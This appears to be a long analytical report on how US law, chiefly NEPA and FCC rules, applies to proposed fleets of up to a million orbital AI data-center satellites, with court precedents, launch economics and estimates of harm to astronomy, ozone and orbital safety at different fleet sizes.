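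Anyone could still ask the FCC to review a particular project. The agency then had to order an assessment if it found that the project "may have a significant environmental impact." In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears most challenges to FCC licenses, ruled that the FCC had wrongly demanded definite proof of harm under this standard. The July petitioners cite that case, *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC*, which concerned birds that die in collisions with communications towers.

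The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the exclusion in November 2022. Its auditors reported in *Satellite Licensing* that the FCC had never documented whether large constellations belonged in a category of harmless decisions. They recommended that the agency determine whether they do, review the exclusion regularly and explain publicly what would count as an exception. The FCC agreed, but its later rule removed satellites from the law without settling whether large constellations are harmless.

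SpaceX cites a different report by the same office, from September 2022, which put the effect of rocket launches on total ozone at "much less than 0.1%". That figure was based on the launches at the time, fewer than 200 a year worldwide, while Starmind would need thousands.

### What the court decided about Starlink

The main precedent on satellites is *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, which SpaceX's side won. In 2022 the FCC licensed 7,500 of the 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX had requested. The International Dark-Sky Association, now DarkSky International, appealed because the FCC had done no environmental assessment. In July 2024 a panel of three judges upheld the license in an opinion by Judge Rao.

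The FCC had relied on two European Space Agency studies to assess pollution from launches and re-entries. The association had submitted a report that stressed how little scientists knew about emissions from large constellations. The court found it reasonable for the FCC to prefer the European studies, partly because the association's report covered all 29,988 satellites, but the FCC had licensed only a quarter of them.

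The court allowed the FCC to count SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites, along with conditions in the license, as reasons to expect no significant harm from their brightness. For rocket launches, it let the FCC rely on an environmental review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches.

The ruling also helps the critics, because the court rejected SpaceX's argument that the association had no right to sue. One member, the astronomer James Lowenthal, had described how light pollution harmed his research, his teaching and his enjoyment of the night sky. The judges accepted that this kind of harm was enough to bring a case.

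SpaceX overstated the court record in its March filing when it wrote that the FCC and the courts had "consistently rejected these exact arguments." In 2022, the court ruled that the risk of a collision was too speculative to give the satellite company Viasat a right to sue, so it never decided whether NEPA required a review. The judges did decide that question in 2024, but in a case about 7,500 satellites, and Starmind is 133 times as large.

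The science has changed too. The FCC chose the European studies before Murphy's team reported in 2023 that it had found spacecraft metals in the stratosphere. When the FCC approved more Starlink satellites in January 2026, it again refused a review and said petitioners had "not presented any new information on the record." The July petition gave the agency much of the newer research.

### The argument for a single review

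The July petition by DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility is based on the idea that the four fleets would share the same ozone layer, night sky and orbits. If the FCC looked at each application separately, it might find each time that 20,000 or 50,000 more satellites would make little difference, and never consider the total.

A 1976 Supreme Court case about coal mining on the Great Plains, *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, supports this argument. The court wrote that when several proposals before an agency would have cumulative effects on one region, the agency must consider those effects together. But the Sierra Club lost, and the justices largely let agencies choose which projects to group. The FCC could argue that Cowboy Space's single ring and SpaceX's million satellites are too different for one study.

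The petitioners also argued that a shared review would help the companies, because the FCC could examine each application faster once it had studied the common effects. Under the 2023 changes to NEPA, an agency can generally rely on a programmatic review for five years.

They filed the petition in three legal forms: a general request that the agency must answer within a "reasonable time," a request to review projects that the exclusion would otherwise cover, and an objection to each application. The objection to SpaceX's plan came after March 6, the deadline for formal petitions given in the FCC's notice of February 4. However, the agency accepts informal objections after such deadlines, and critics had raised NEPA before the deadline. The application drew well over a thousand public comments, including one by Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026), in *Comment*, on how NEPA applied to the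 decision. Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

### How the FCC took satellites out of the law

SpaceX first argued that NEPA does not apply in space. Even if it did, the company wrote, critics would have to show "extraordinary circumstances" under the 1986 exclusion, and they had not done so.

The FCC had already begun to move toward SpaceX's first position. Its *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2025), published in August, proposed excluding operations in space from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) because their effects fall outside the United States. The FCC also invited comments on whether some of these operations might have effects inside the country. The think tank TechFreedom (2025) argued that NEPA had never applied in space. It wrote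 that Congress says so explicitly when it wants a law to apply there, and has done so several times.

The FCC voted on the rule on September 30, 2026, while the July petition was pending. In its summary of the draft order, the agency listed the "launch, deployment, and operation of space stations" (its term for any satellites) among the activities that are not "major Federal actions," the category that triggers NEPA. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* that the rule also exempts much wireless equipment on the ground. The rule governs only the FCC's own decisions, so the FAA must still decide what review a launch license needs.

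ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, praised the vote for ending "dubious and drawn-out reviews" and said opponents had used NEPA as a weapon in court. That complaint fits some projects on the ground better than satellites. As the news site Pirate Wires noted before the vote, the FCC had not required detailed assessments of satellites by default since 1986. The FCC's critics could petition and sue, but the Starlink license stayed in force throughout the appeal, and SpaceX kept launching.

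Even without NEPA, the FCC could in principle consider pollution or brightness when it decides whether a license serves the public interest. A second change that summer narrowed this option. On July 22, all three commissioners voted to adopt "bright-line criteria" for when a satellite application meets the public interest test, with closer review only in exceptional circumstances. An application for a million satellites is a strong candidate for closer review, but the FCC decides which circumstances are exceptional.

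### Are the effects "entirely outside" the United States?

In 2023 Congress exempted "extraterritorial activities or decisions" from NEPA, which it defined as those "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States." SpaceX argues that operating satellites, including bringing them down, is "inarguably extraterritorial."

That argument relies on the satellites being in orbit, but Congress's definition depends on where their effects occur. Some effects would clearly reach the United States. People in Arizona would see the satellites if they were bright enough, and stray radio noise could reach telescopes in West Virginia and New Mexico. If the ozone layer thinned over Texas, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground there. Because of the word "entirely," a single effect inside the country should be enough to defeat the exception.

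SpaceX's case for the project makes its position harder to defend. The company told the FCC that orbital data centers would relieve American power grids, save water and reduce local pollution. Those would be environmental effects on the ground in the United States.

The FCC has questioned whether sunlight reflecting off a satellite counts as an environmental effect. It could also argue that ozone loss is too uncertain to consider, but uncertainty bears on whether an effect is significant, not on where it occurs.

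The FCC might have a stronger argument under another part of the definition, which limits "major Federal actions" to those under substantial federal control. It could argue that it merely assigns radio frequencies and that SpaceX is responsible for the rest. The November order weakens that argument because the FCC also fixed the satellites' altitudes, set deadlines for deployment and held back most of the fleet until SpaceX submits a better debris plan.

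Opponents often cite *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, a 1993 case about the National Science Foundation's plan to burn food waste at an American research station in Antarctica without a NEPA review. The appeals court in Washington ruled that NEPA applied, because the law governs how agencies make decisions and the foundation had made this one in the United States. No other country had recognized sovereignty over Antarctica, so a review would not interfere with foreign law. The judges also mentioned outer space as a similar place.

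*Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how challengers could use this reasoning. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty in space, and SpaceX cites it to argue that space is outside US jurisdiction.

*Massey* is a weaker precedent than it looks. Morgan Lewis notes that later courts have been more reluctant to apply American laws abroad, even where no other government has authority. Congress also added its exception 30 years after the case. If the incinerator's smoke stayed in Antarctica, a court today might well find that all the incinerator's effects were outside US jurisdiction. But critics of the data centers need *Massey* less than earlier challengers did, because they can point to effects in the United States.

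Judges would also defer less to the FCC on this question than the court did in 2024, when it asked only whether the agency had reasonably judged the evidence. The meaning of "entirely outside" is a question of law, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must answer such questions without deferring to the agency.

### Which effects belong to the license?

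Even if NEPA applies, the FCC would not have to study everything connected with an orbital data center. In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed such reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency that approved the line for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the wells and refineries were separate projects that the agency did not regulate. It also told judges to give agencies wide latitude in deciding how far a review should go.

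According to Morgan Lewis, the court said an agency may have to consider distant effects that come from the project itself, such as runoff that flows downstream and emissions that drift downwind. Metal dust from a burning satellite resembles those emissions. It is harder to determine which agency is responsible for each effect.

| Effect | Could it reach the United States? | Who reviews it now? |
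|---|---|---|
| Light from satellites | Yes | No agency |
| Metal from satellites that burn up | Yes, by damaging the ozone layer | No agency |
| Launch exhaust | Yes | FAA, one launch site at a time |
| Collisions | Mainly in orbit, though debris can fall | FCC, under its debris rules |

Launch exhaust is the weakest basis for a case against the FCC, because the FAA licenses the launches and studies their effects. The court accepted that division of work in 2024.

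Re-entry is a much stronger basis for requiring a review. Morgan Lewis suggests that FAA licensing could complicate this claim as well, but the FAA licenses the re-entry of vehicles built to survive it, such as capsules and Starship's upper stage, not satellites that burn up at the end of their lives. The FCC regulates the disposal of those satellites through its five-year rule, so it would have difficulty arguing that the resulting dust is part of someone else's project.

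The light also comes directly from the licensed satellites, and no other agency regulates it. Critics would still have to persuade the FCC or a court that the effect may be significant. For re-entry, the amount of metal supports their case, though its effects are uncertain. For brightness, SpaceX could cite its plans to dim the satellites, as it did successfully with Starlink.

### The license for the first mirror

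According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the FCC had already declined to consider concerns about optical astronomy when it licensed Reflect Orbital's first mirror on July 10, because its rules do not address them. The FCC also found that the public benefit of testing a new technology outweighed the reflector's risks.

The application was for one test satellite, so the agency did not have to decide what effects 50,000 mirrors would have. That is a reasonable way to treat an experiment, but it does not settle when anyone would examine the whole plan. Opponents filed a challenge to the license in August.

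Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* describes a gap in oversight among three agencies. The FAA covers launches and re-entries, the FCC covers radio frequencies, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, but none of them is responsible for deciding how bright a satellite may be.

### The November order

The FCC approved Starmind on November 25 without an environmental review, despite opposing petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the agency ruled that any effects on the environment or astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. This effectively denied the July petition's main request.

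In the Starlink case, the FCC had looked at the environmental evidence and concluded that the harm would be insignificant, and the court upheld that judgment. In November the agency declined to make such a judgment, so the 2024 ruling gives it little protection if a court decides that NEPA does apply.

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines, but the agency set a schedule that runs from November 2033 to November 2040. A company that misses a deadline risks losing the right to launch the rest of its fleet, which adds to the pressure on SpaceX to deploy before scientists understand re-entry better.

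The published accounts of the order mention no binding limit on brightness. That fits the FCC's view of its own powers and leaves magnitude 7 as a voluntary target for SpaceX. The agency went further in 2022, when it attached conditions to the Starlink license and told the court that they would help prevent significant harm.

### Reactions and routes to court

*FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes FCC Chairman Brendan Carr as saying that the approval "opens a bold new frontier." Musk predicted that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world." The astrophysicist Adam Becker said the plan was "a fantasy" and "not going to happen."

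The American Astronomical Society, "disheartened and dismayed," argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. Environmental groups objected to the lack of a review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). The Secure World Foundation, a research group that promotes the sustainable use of space, had earlier asked the FCC for a "robust technical review" of launches, re-entries and effects on astronomy.

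*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reported on December 7 that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the license. They may not be able to go straight to court. The order's number, DA 26-1273, marks it as a decision FCC staff made on the commissioners' behalf. Under federal communications law, opponents must first ask the commissioners to review such a decision, normally within 30 days, which gives them until late December.

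The commissioners have no firm deadline to answer, and the license remains in force in the meantime unless they or a court suspend it, so a long wait would favor SpaceX. Opponents could also challenge the legality of the September rule, either directly or when they appeal the license.

A win in court might bring critics less than they hope for. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court wrote that a flawed review does not automatically cancel a project's approval. The FCC did no review, which is a more serious failing, but a court could still order one and leave the license in place. SpaceX could then keep launching while the agency worked on the review.

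### The companies still waiting

Only SpaceX had an approval when the order came out. Applications from Blue Origin, Starcloud and Cowboy Space were still pending. With the September rule in force, the FCC is unlikely to order an environmental review for any of them.

Blue Origin's main obstacle is more likely to be debris. In April NASA told the FCC that Blue Origin's application had "limited technical detail" and no plan for limiting orbital debris. Competitors may also slow the company down. Amazon, which Bezos also founded, had petitioned against SpaceX's plan. SpaceX sent that petition to the FCC and asked the agency to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin.

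The petitioners can still ask for a review of the remaining three fleets. But the FCC's most important decision was on Starmind, which has most of the proposed satellites, and the FCC made it without a review.

### What the FAA can do

The FAA may now have more power than the FCC over the size of the fleet. SpaceX needs FAA permission for every launch, and NEPA still applies to launch licenses. Starmind would need far more launches than the FAA has approved so far, so SpaceX would have to request increases many times, and the public could demand an environmental study each time.

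The FAA has so far reviewed Starship one launch site at a time. That works for noise, wildlife and beach closures, but soot from every site ends up in the same stratosphere. A programmatic review, which would consider launches from all sites together, would cover the soot, and the FAA could do one without waiting for the FCC. The FAA could also require SpaceX to measure its engine emissions.

Politics make this less likely. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launches wherever the law allows. Under *Seven County*, the FAA could also argue that satellites burning up years later are not part of the launch it licenses. The metal they release could then go unreviewed by either agency.

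### What other countries and the UN can do

No international body can veto an American satellite license. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States is responsible for what its companies do in space and must consider the interests of other countries. A government that expects harmful interference with its own space activities can ask for consultations. But the treaty creates no court to settle disputes and sets no limits on brightness or pollution.

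A separate 1972 treaty makes a country liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground abroad. Canada used it after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over the country's north in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. The treaty could help victims of falling debris, but it would be far harder to prove that one company's satellites had caused a particular case of skin cancer by thinning the ozone layer.

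The UN's International Telecommunication Union coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use, but it has little control over Starmind because the system would rely mainly on lasers. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has put dark skies and large constellations on its agenda. It works by consensus, so the United States can block any proposal, and the committee's guidelines are voluntary.

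The Montreal Protocol has a better record. Its members have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they could in principle extend it to rocket soot or alumina. Doing so would take years of negotiation and much firmer evidence than scientists have now.

Other governments have more immediate influence through their own markets. Starmind's answers would reach customers through Starlink, and SpaceX needs each country's permission to offer Starlink there. A government could make that permission depend on how bright the company's satellites are or how it disposes of them. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 draft of an EU Space Act would apply rules on debris, light pollution and environmental footprints to foreign operators that serve European customers. One small country would have little influence, but losing a market as large as the European Union would be costly for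 SpaceX.

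## Will fleets this large be built, and would smaller ones do harm?

Regulators show little sign of capping these fleets soon, so their size will depend mostly on how many satellites SpaceX and its rivals can afford to launch. Over the next decade that is probably far fewer than a million, but some of the harms would begin with a few thousand.

### Why companies ask for more than they launch

Companies commonly file for more orbits than they end up using, as Boley and colleagues note, and SpaceX has done so before. The FCC approved a separate SpaceX constellation of about 7,500 satellites in its *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2018). Those satellites would have used the V-band, a range of high radio frequencies. SpaceX later dropped the constellation and put V-band equipment on its second-generation Starlinks instead, according to a January 2026 FCC order. The company had asked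 for 29,988 of those Starlinks, but the FCC had approved only 7,500 before that January. Just over 5,000 were in orbit by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves 7,500 More Starlink Gen2 Satellites*.

A company risks little by asking for more satellites than it will launch. The FCC normally requires it to have half its fleet working within six years and to post a bond of at most $5 million, which is released once the company reaches that halfway mark. If the company then misses the final deadline, the FCC caps the license at the number of satellites in operation, so a company that asked for 10,000 and launched 6,000 would keep its 6,000. SpaceX asked the FCC to excuse Starmind from both the bond and the deadlines, and the FCC gave it twelve years to reach half the fleet.

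A very large plan can also attract investors. SpaceX featured orbital data centers prominently when it went public in June 2026 at a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) warns that space companies may offer an "illusion of a solution" to justify high valuations.

Still, overfiling is a weak reason to dismiss the warnings. Boley and colleagues recall that people cited it when they called early concerns about 100,000 satellites exaggerated. SpaceX has since launched more than 10,000 Starlinks.

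### The case for a very large fleet

Musk's goal goes beyond the license. He wants to launch a million tons of satellites each year, adding 100 gigawatts of AI computing, according to Engadget's *Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth*. A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would provide 120 gigawatts, and replacing a fifth of them each year would add only 24 gigawatts. For 200,000 new satellites a year to add 100 gigawatts, each would have to supply about 500 kilowatts. The space engineer Andrew McCalip told Engadget that 100 gigawatts would take about 25,000 Starship flights.

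Demand for computing could support a large fleet. Forethought writes that demand for data centers may more than double by 2030 and cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the United States by mid-2025. Tokos reports that Anthropic has expressed interest in orbital data centers through a partnership with SpaceX and that Google was in talks with SpaceX.

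Whether customers would pay for computing in orbit depends mainly on the price of a launch. Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips in every case.

| Where the data center runs | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the power grid | none | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and gas | none | $36.8 billion |
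| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | none | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, an orbital data center costs 28% more than a grid-connected one. At $100, it becomes slightly cheaper, but the two lower-cost cases also assume lighter servers and cooling equipment.

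Launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought's slower scenario for building the fleet uses 1,095 Starship launches for four gigawatts, or about 41,000 tons per gigawatt if each rocket carries 150 tons. At that weight, replacing the conservative case's launch price of $250 per kilogram with today's price would add about $51 billion per gigawatt. Data centers in orbit would then cost roughly $100 billion per gigawatt, 2.6 times as much as those on the ground.

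Such cost ratios depend heavily on whether they include the chips, which cost the same in orbit and on the ground. Excluding chips, an orbital data center costs almost twice as much as the grid-connected one, even at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

### How far has Starship come?

Forethought estimates that launching cargo on a Starship thrown away after one flight would cost about $475 per kilogram. If SpaceX reused only the booster, the cost would be about $228. To get below $100, it would have to fly both the booster and the upper stage about ten times each.

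SpaceX moved closer to this on September 28, 2026, when Starship reached orbit for the first time, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 working Starlink satellites. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that Starship completed nearly two orbits, but SpaceX shortened the mission after one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early.

The 15th flight, on November 13, released another 26. SpaceX had planned to catch both halves of the rocket with the mechanical arms of its launch tower, but the booster splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico instead, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The Ship came back the next day after 22.5 hours, and the tower caught it, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

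SpaceX had already caught boosters and flown one again, but this was the first Ship it had caught. The next test is whether a Ship can fly again soon without expensive repairs to its heat shield. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

SpaceX's rivals are further behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tons and discards its upper stage. If Project Sunrise's satellites weighed 3.5 tons each, New Glenn could carry 12 at a time, and Blue Origin would need about 860 launches a year to keep 51,600 in orbit.

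### What could 145 launches a year support?

The FAA's approvals for Starship's launch sites add up to 145 flights a year. If each satellite weighed three and a half tons and each flight carried 150 tons, a full Starmind fleet would need about 4,800 flights a year.

But 145 launches a year could still maintain a substantial fleet. At 42 satellites per launch, SpaceX could put up about 6,100 a year, enough to maintain a fleet of some 30,000 if each satellite lasts five years. The fleet would be about 9,000 with the heaviest satellites and smallest payload considered earlier, and about 73,000 with the lightest satellites and largest payload. These figures assume that every flight carries data centers, although SpaceX also needs Starship for Starlink and for NASA's Moon program.

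Forethought thinks the limit probably won't stop the companies, because the Trump administration has told agencies to speed up launch approvals. Forethought also warns that raising the limit a hundredfold could provoke new political opposition.

### Heat, radiation and dead chips

Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 200,000 square meters. That would be a serious obstacle for one giant station, but SpaceX's design is much smaller. The heat *P* that a flat panel radiates from both sides is

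*P* = 2*εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the panel's area, *T* is its temperature in kelvins, and *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. At 40 °C, or 313 kelvins, each square meter of panel radiates about 980 watts. A satellite that uses 120 kilowatts would need about 120 square meters, plus some extra because the panel also absorbs heat from the Earth and the Sun. That would fit within the 800 square meters SpaceX has described. The radiators in Tokos's example could remove nearly 200 megawatts of heat, as much as 1,600 of SpaceX's satellites produce.

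Dividing the computing among small satellites makes each one easier to build, but the total radiator area stays the same. A million satellites would need about 120 square kilometers of radiators, all of which could reflect sunlight.

Kevin Hicks, a former NASA systems engineer, told Engadget he doubted that the cooling systems would last. In Forethought's worst case, with radiators no better than the space station's, cooling would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. An orbital data center would then cost slightly more than one powered by the grid.

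Radiation looks manageable at low altitudes. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and found no permanent failures at about 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 km. But most of SpaceX's satellites would fly higher, where radiation is stronger. Benjamin Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that nobody knows how many temporary errors the newest chips would make in orbit.

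Failed chips are probably a larger cost. Forethought adds 38% to the price of everything except the chips, because a dead chip leaves its share of the solar panels and radiators unused. Forethought and McCalip both use a yearly failure rate of 9%, but both take it from a training cluster that Meta ran on the ground, so their agreement is little evidence of the failure rate in space.

### The first test satellites

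Companies have started testing AI chips in orbit, but only on small satellites. Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. An H100 draws at most about 0.7 kilowatts, so SpaceX's AI1 would have to shed well over a hundred times as much heat.

Google scheduled the launch of its first Suncatcher prototype for October 1, 2026, ahead of its original target. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, according to The News International's *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (2026). The mission is meant to test how radiation and heat affect the chips.

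SpaceX showed the AI1's design in June but had not launched one by then, despite the headline of The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). In its share prospectus, the company promised a test by 2028, while Axios cites a Reuters report that it told investors it hoped to do this by the end of 2027. Ariel Ekblaw of Rendezvous Robotics expects the first versions to be modest and thinks purpose-built installations may appear "within 10 years."

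### How large a fleet is plausible?

Forethought's two scenarios for the growth of orbital computing differ widely in fleet size. In the slower one, SpaceX masters rapid reuse in mid-2030 and deploys about four gigawatts in 2031, which is 33,000 satellites at 120 kilowatts each. In the faster one, SpaceX masters rapid reuse by 2027, flies more than 10,000 times in 2028 and has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, or about 830,000 satellites.

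Starship met the first condition of the faster scenario when it began deploying the new Starlinks in 2026. But SpaceX has flown the rocket only 15 times, so 10,000 flights in 2028 is very unlikely. Chip production could also limit the fleets before launch capacity does.

A fleet of tens of thousands of satellites by the early or mid-2030s therefore seems realistic if Starship becomes reusable and the first satellites work. Reaching a million by 2040 would also require much cheaper launches, thousands of flights a year and enough customers. That is possible, particularly if AI demand keeps growing quickly, but a million-satellite fleet is a poor basis for predicting how the sky will look in 2032.

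### How many satellites would match the stars?

The sky could change long before SpaceX finished its fleet. Boley and colleagues' counts for a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude can be scaled down to smaller fleets. If a smaller fleet had the same layout, the number of satellites in view would shrink in proportion. Dividing 470 by the share of each fleet in view therefore gives the fleet size at which there would be as many satellites in view as stars brighter than magnitude 5, of which there are about 470.

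| Fleet | Satellites modeled | Share in view and brighter than magnitude 5 | Satellites needed to match the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,198,120 | 6.6% | 7,100 |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 7.5% | 6,300 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 11.6% | 4,000 |

Roughly 4,000 to 7,000 satellites would therefore be enough, if each had a cross-section of 800 square meters and its maker did nothing to dim it. Only 56 stars in that sky are brighter than magnitude 3, so matching those would take fewer satellites, about 650 to 1,000.

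Dimming the satellites raises these thresholds more than anything else. If every satellite were 100 times fainter, it would take a much larger fleet to match the number of stars brighter than magnitude 5: about 31,000 satellites in Cowboy Space's tight ring, 92,000 in Blue Origin's layout or 117,000 in SpaceX's. At SpaceX's target of magnitude 7, the satellites would be too faint to see with the naked eye, however many there were.

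The undimmed figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because the gray-sphere model probably overstates the brightness of a typical satellite. SpaceX's first satellites would have to fly below 600 km until the FCC accepts a debris plan for the higher bands. At these lower altitudes they would look brighter because they are closer, but fewer would be above the horizon at once, and they would enter the Earth's shadow sooner after dusk.

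### Harm at three fleet sizes

The next table applies the same approach to the other harms. It assumes that each satellite weighs three and a half tons and lasts five years, and that each Starship carries 150 tons. The soot figures use the untested rate from the NASA climate simulations, so they could be far too high.

| | 10,000 satellites | 100,000 satellites | 1,000,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
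| Undimmed satellites in view, brighter than magnitude 5 | 660 | 6,600 | 66,000 |
| Re-entries a year | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Mass re-entering, tons a year | 7,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| Alumina, tons a year | 840–3,500 | 8,400–35,000 | 84,000–350,000 |
| Starship launches a year | 48 | 480 | 4,800 |
| Launch soot, tons a year | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

Ten thousand satellites would be enough to outnumber the visible stars if SpaceX didn't dim them. They would also at least double the alumina that re-entries now produce. But the effects on ozone and climate would probably be too small to measure, since in one model even 1,700 tons of soot a year caused an ozone loss that was hard to distinguish from natural variation.

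The atmospheric warnings are more serious for a fleet of 100,000 satellites, which could produce as much alumina as NOAA modeled and more soot than the smaller NASA case. Both simulations showed clear changes in the atmosphere. The fleet alone would also reach the European Southern Observatory's proposed limit of 100,000 for all satellites combined.

Harm to telescopes shrinks more slowly than the fleet. In the Rubin simulation, a fleet one-tenth the size caused about a third as much pixel loss near dusk and dawn.

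The danger of collisions falls much faster, with the square of the number of satellites. If SpaceX launched a tenth of the fleet, spread evenly over the same orbits, and 1% of the satellites failed, the dead ones in its highest 30-degree group would collide once every two or three years instead of every week or two. With a hundredth of the fleet, a collision would take centuries. But SpaceX could instead fill some layers and leave others empty. If it put 100,000 satellites into that one group, dead ones would still collide every month or two.

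The most extreme warnings apply only to fleets of several hundred thousand satellites or more. They include a sky with 100 times as many satellites as stars, ozone losses of several percent from soot, frequent collisions at many altitudes, and 20 casualties a year from falling debris. With 10,000 satellites that only just met NASA's safety limit, debris would cause about one casualty every five years.

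### Several small fleets can make a large one

A company that launches a small part of its plan may not do much damage alone, but the atmosphere receives pollution from all the companies. If each of the four American applicants launched a tenth of what it has requested, they would have about 116,000 data centers in orbit. If SpaceX launched none and the other three carried out their plans in full, the total would be 159,600.

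The effects on the night sky also add up, though the fleets would not all look brightest at the same time. Cowboy Space's ring would be brightest later in the evening than the others, so it would prolong the disturbance as well as add to it. A telescope might be able to point away from one narrow ring, but Boley and colleagues warn that this would be harder with several rings from several operators.

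They also point out that different governments may supervise these operators. The FCC could limit the American fleets but has no control over data centers that China launches under its own licenses.
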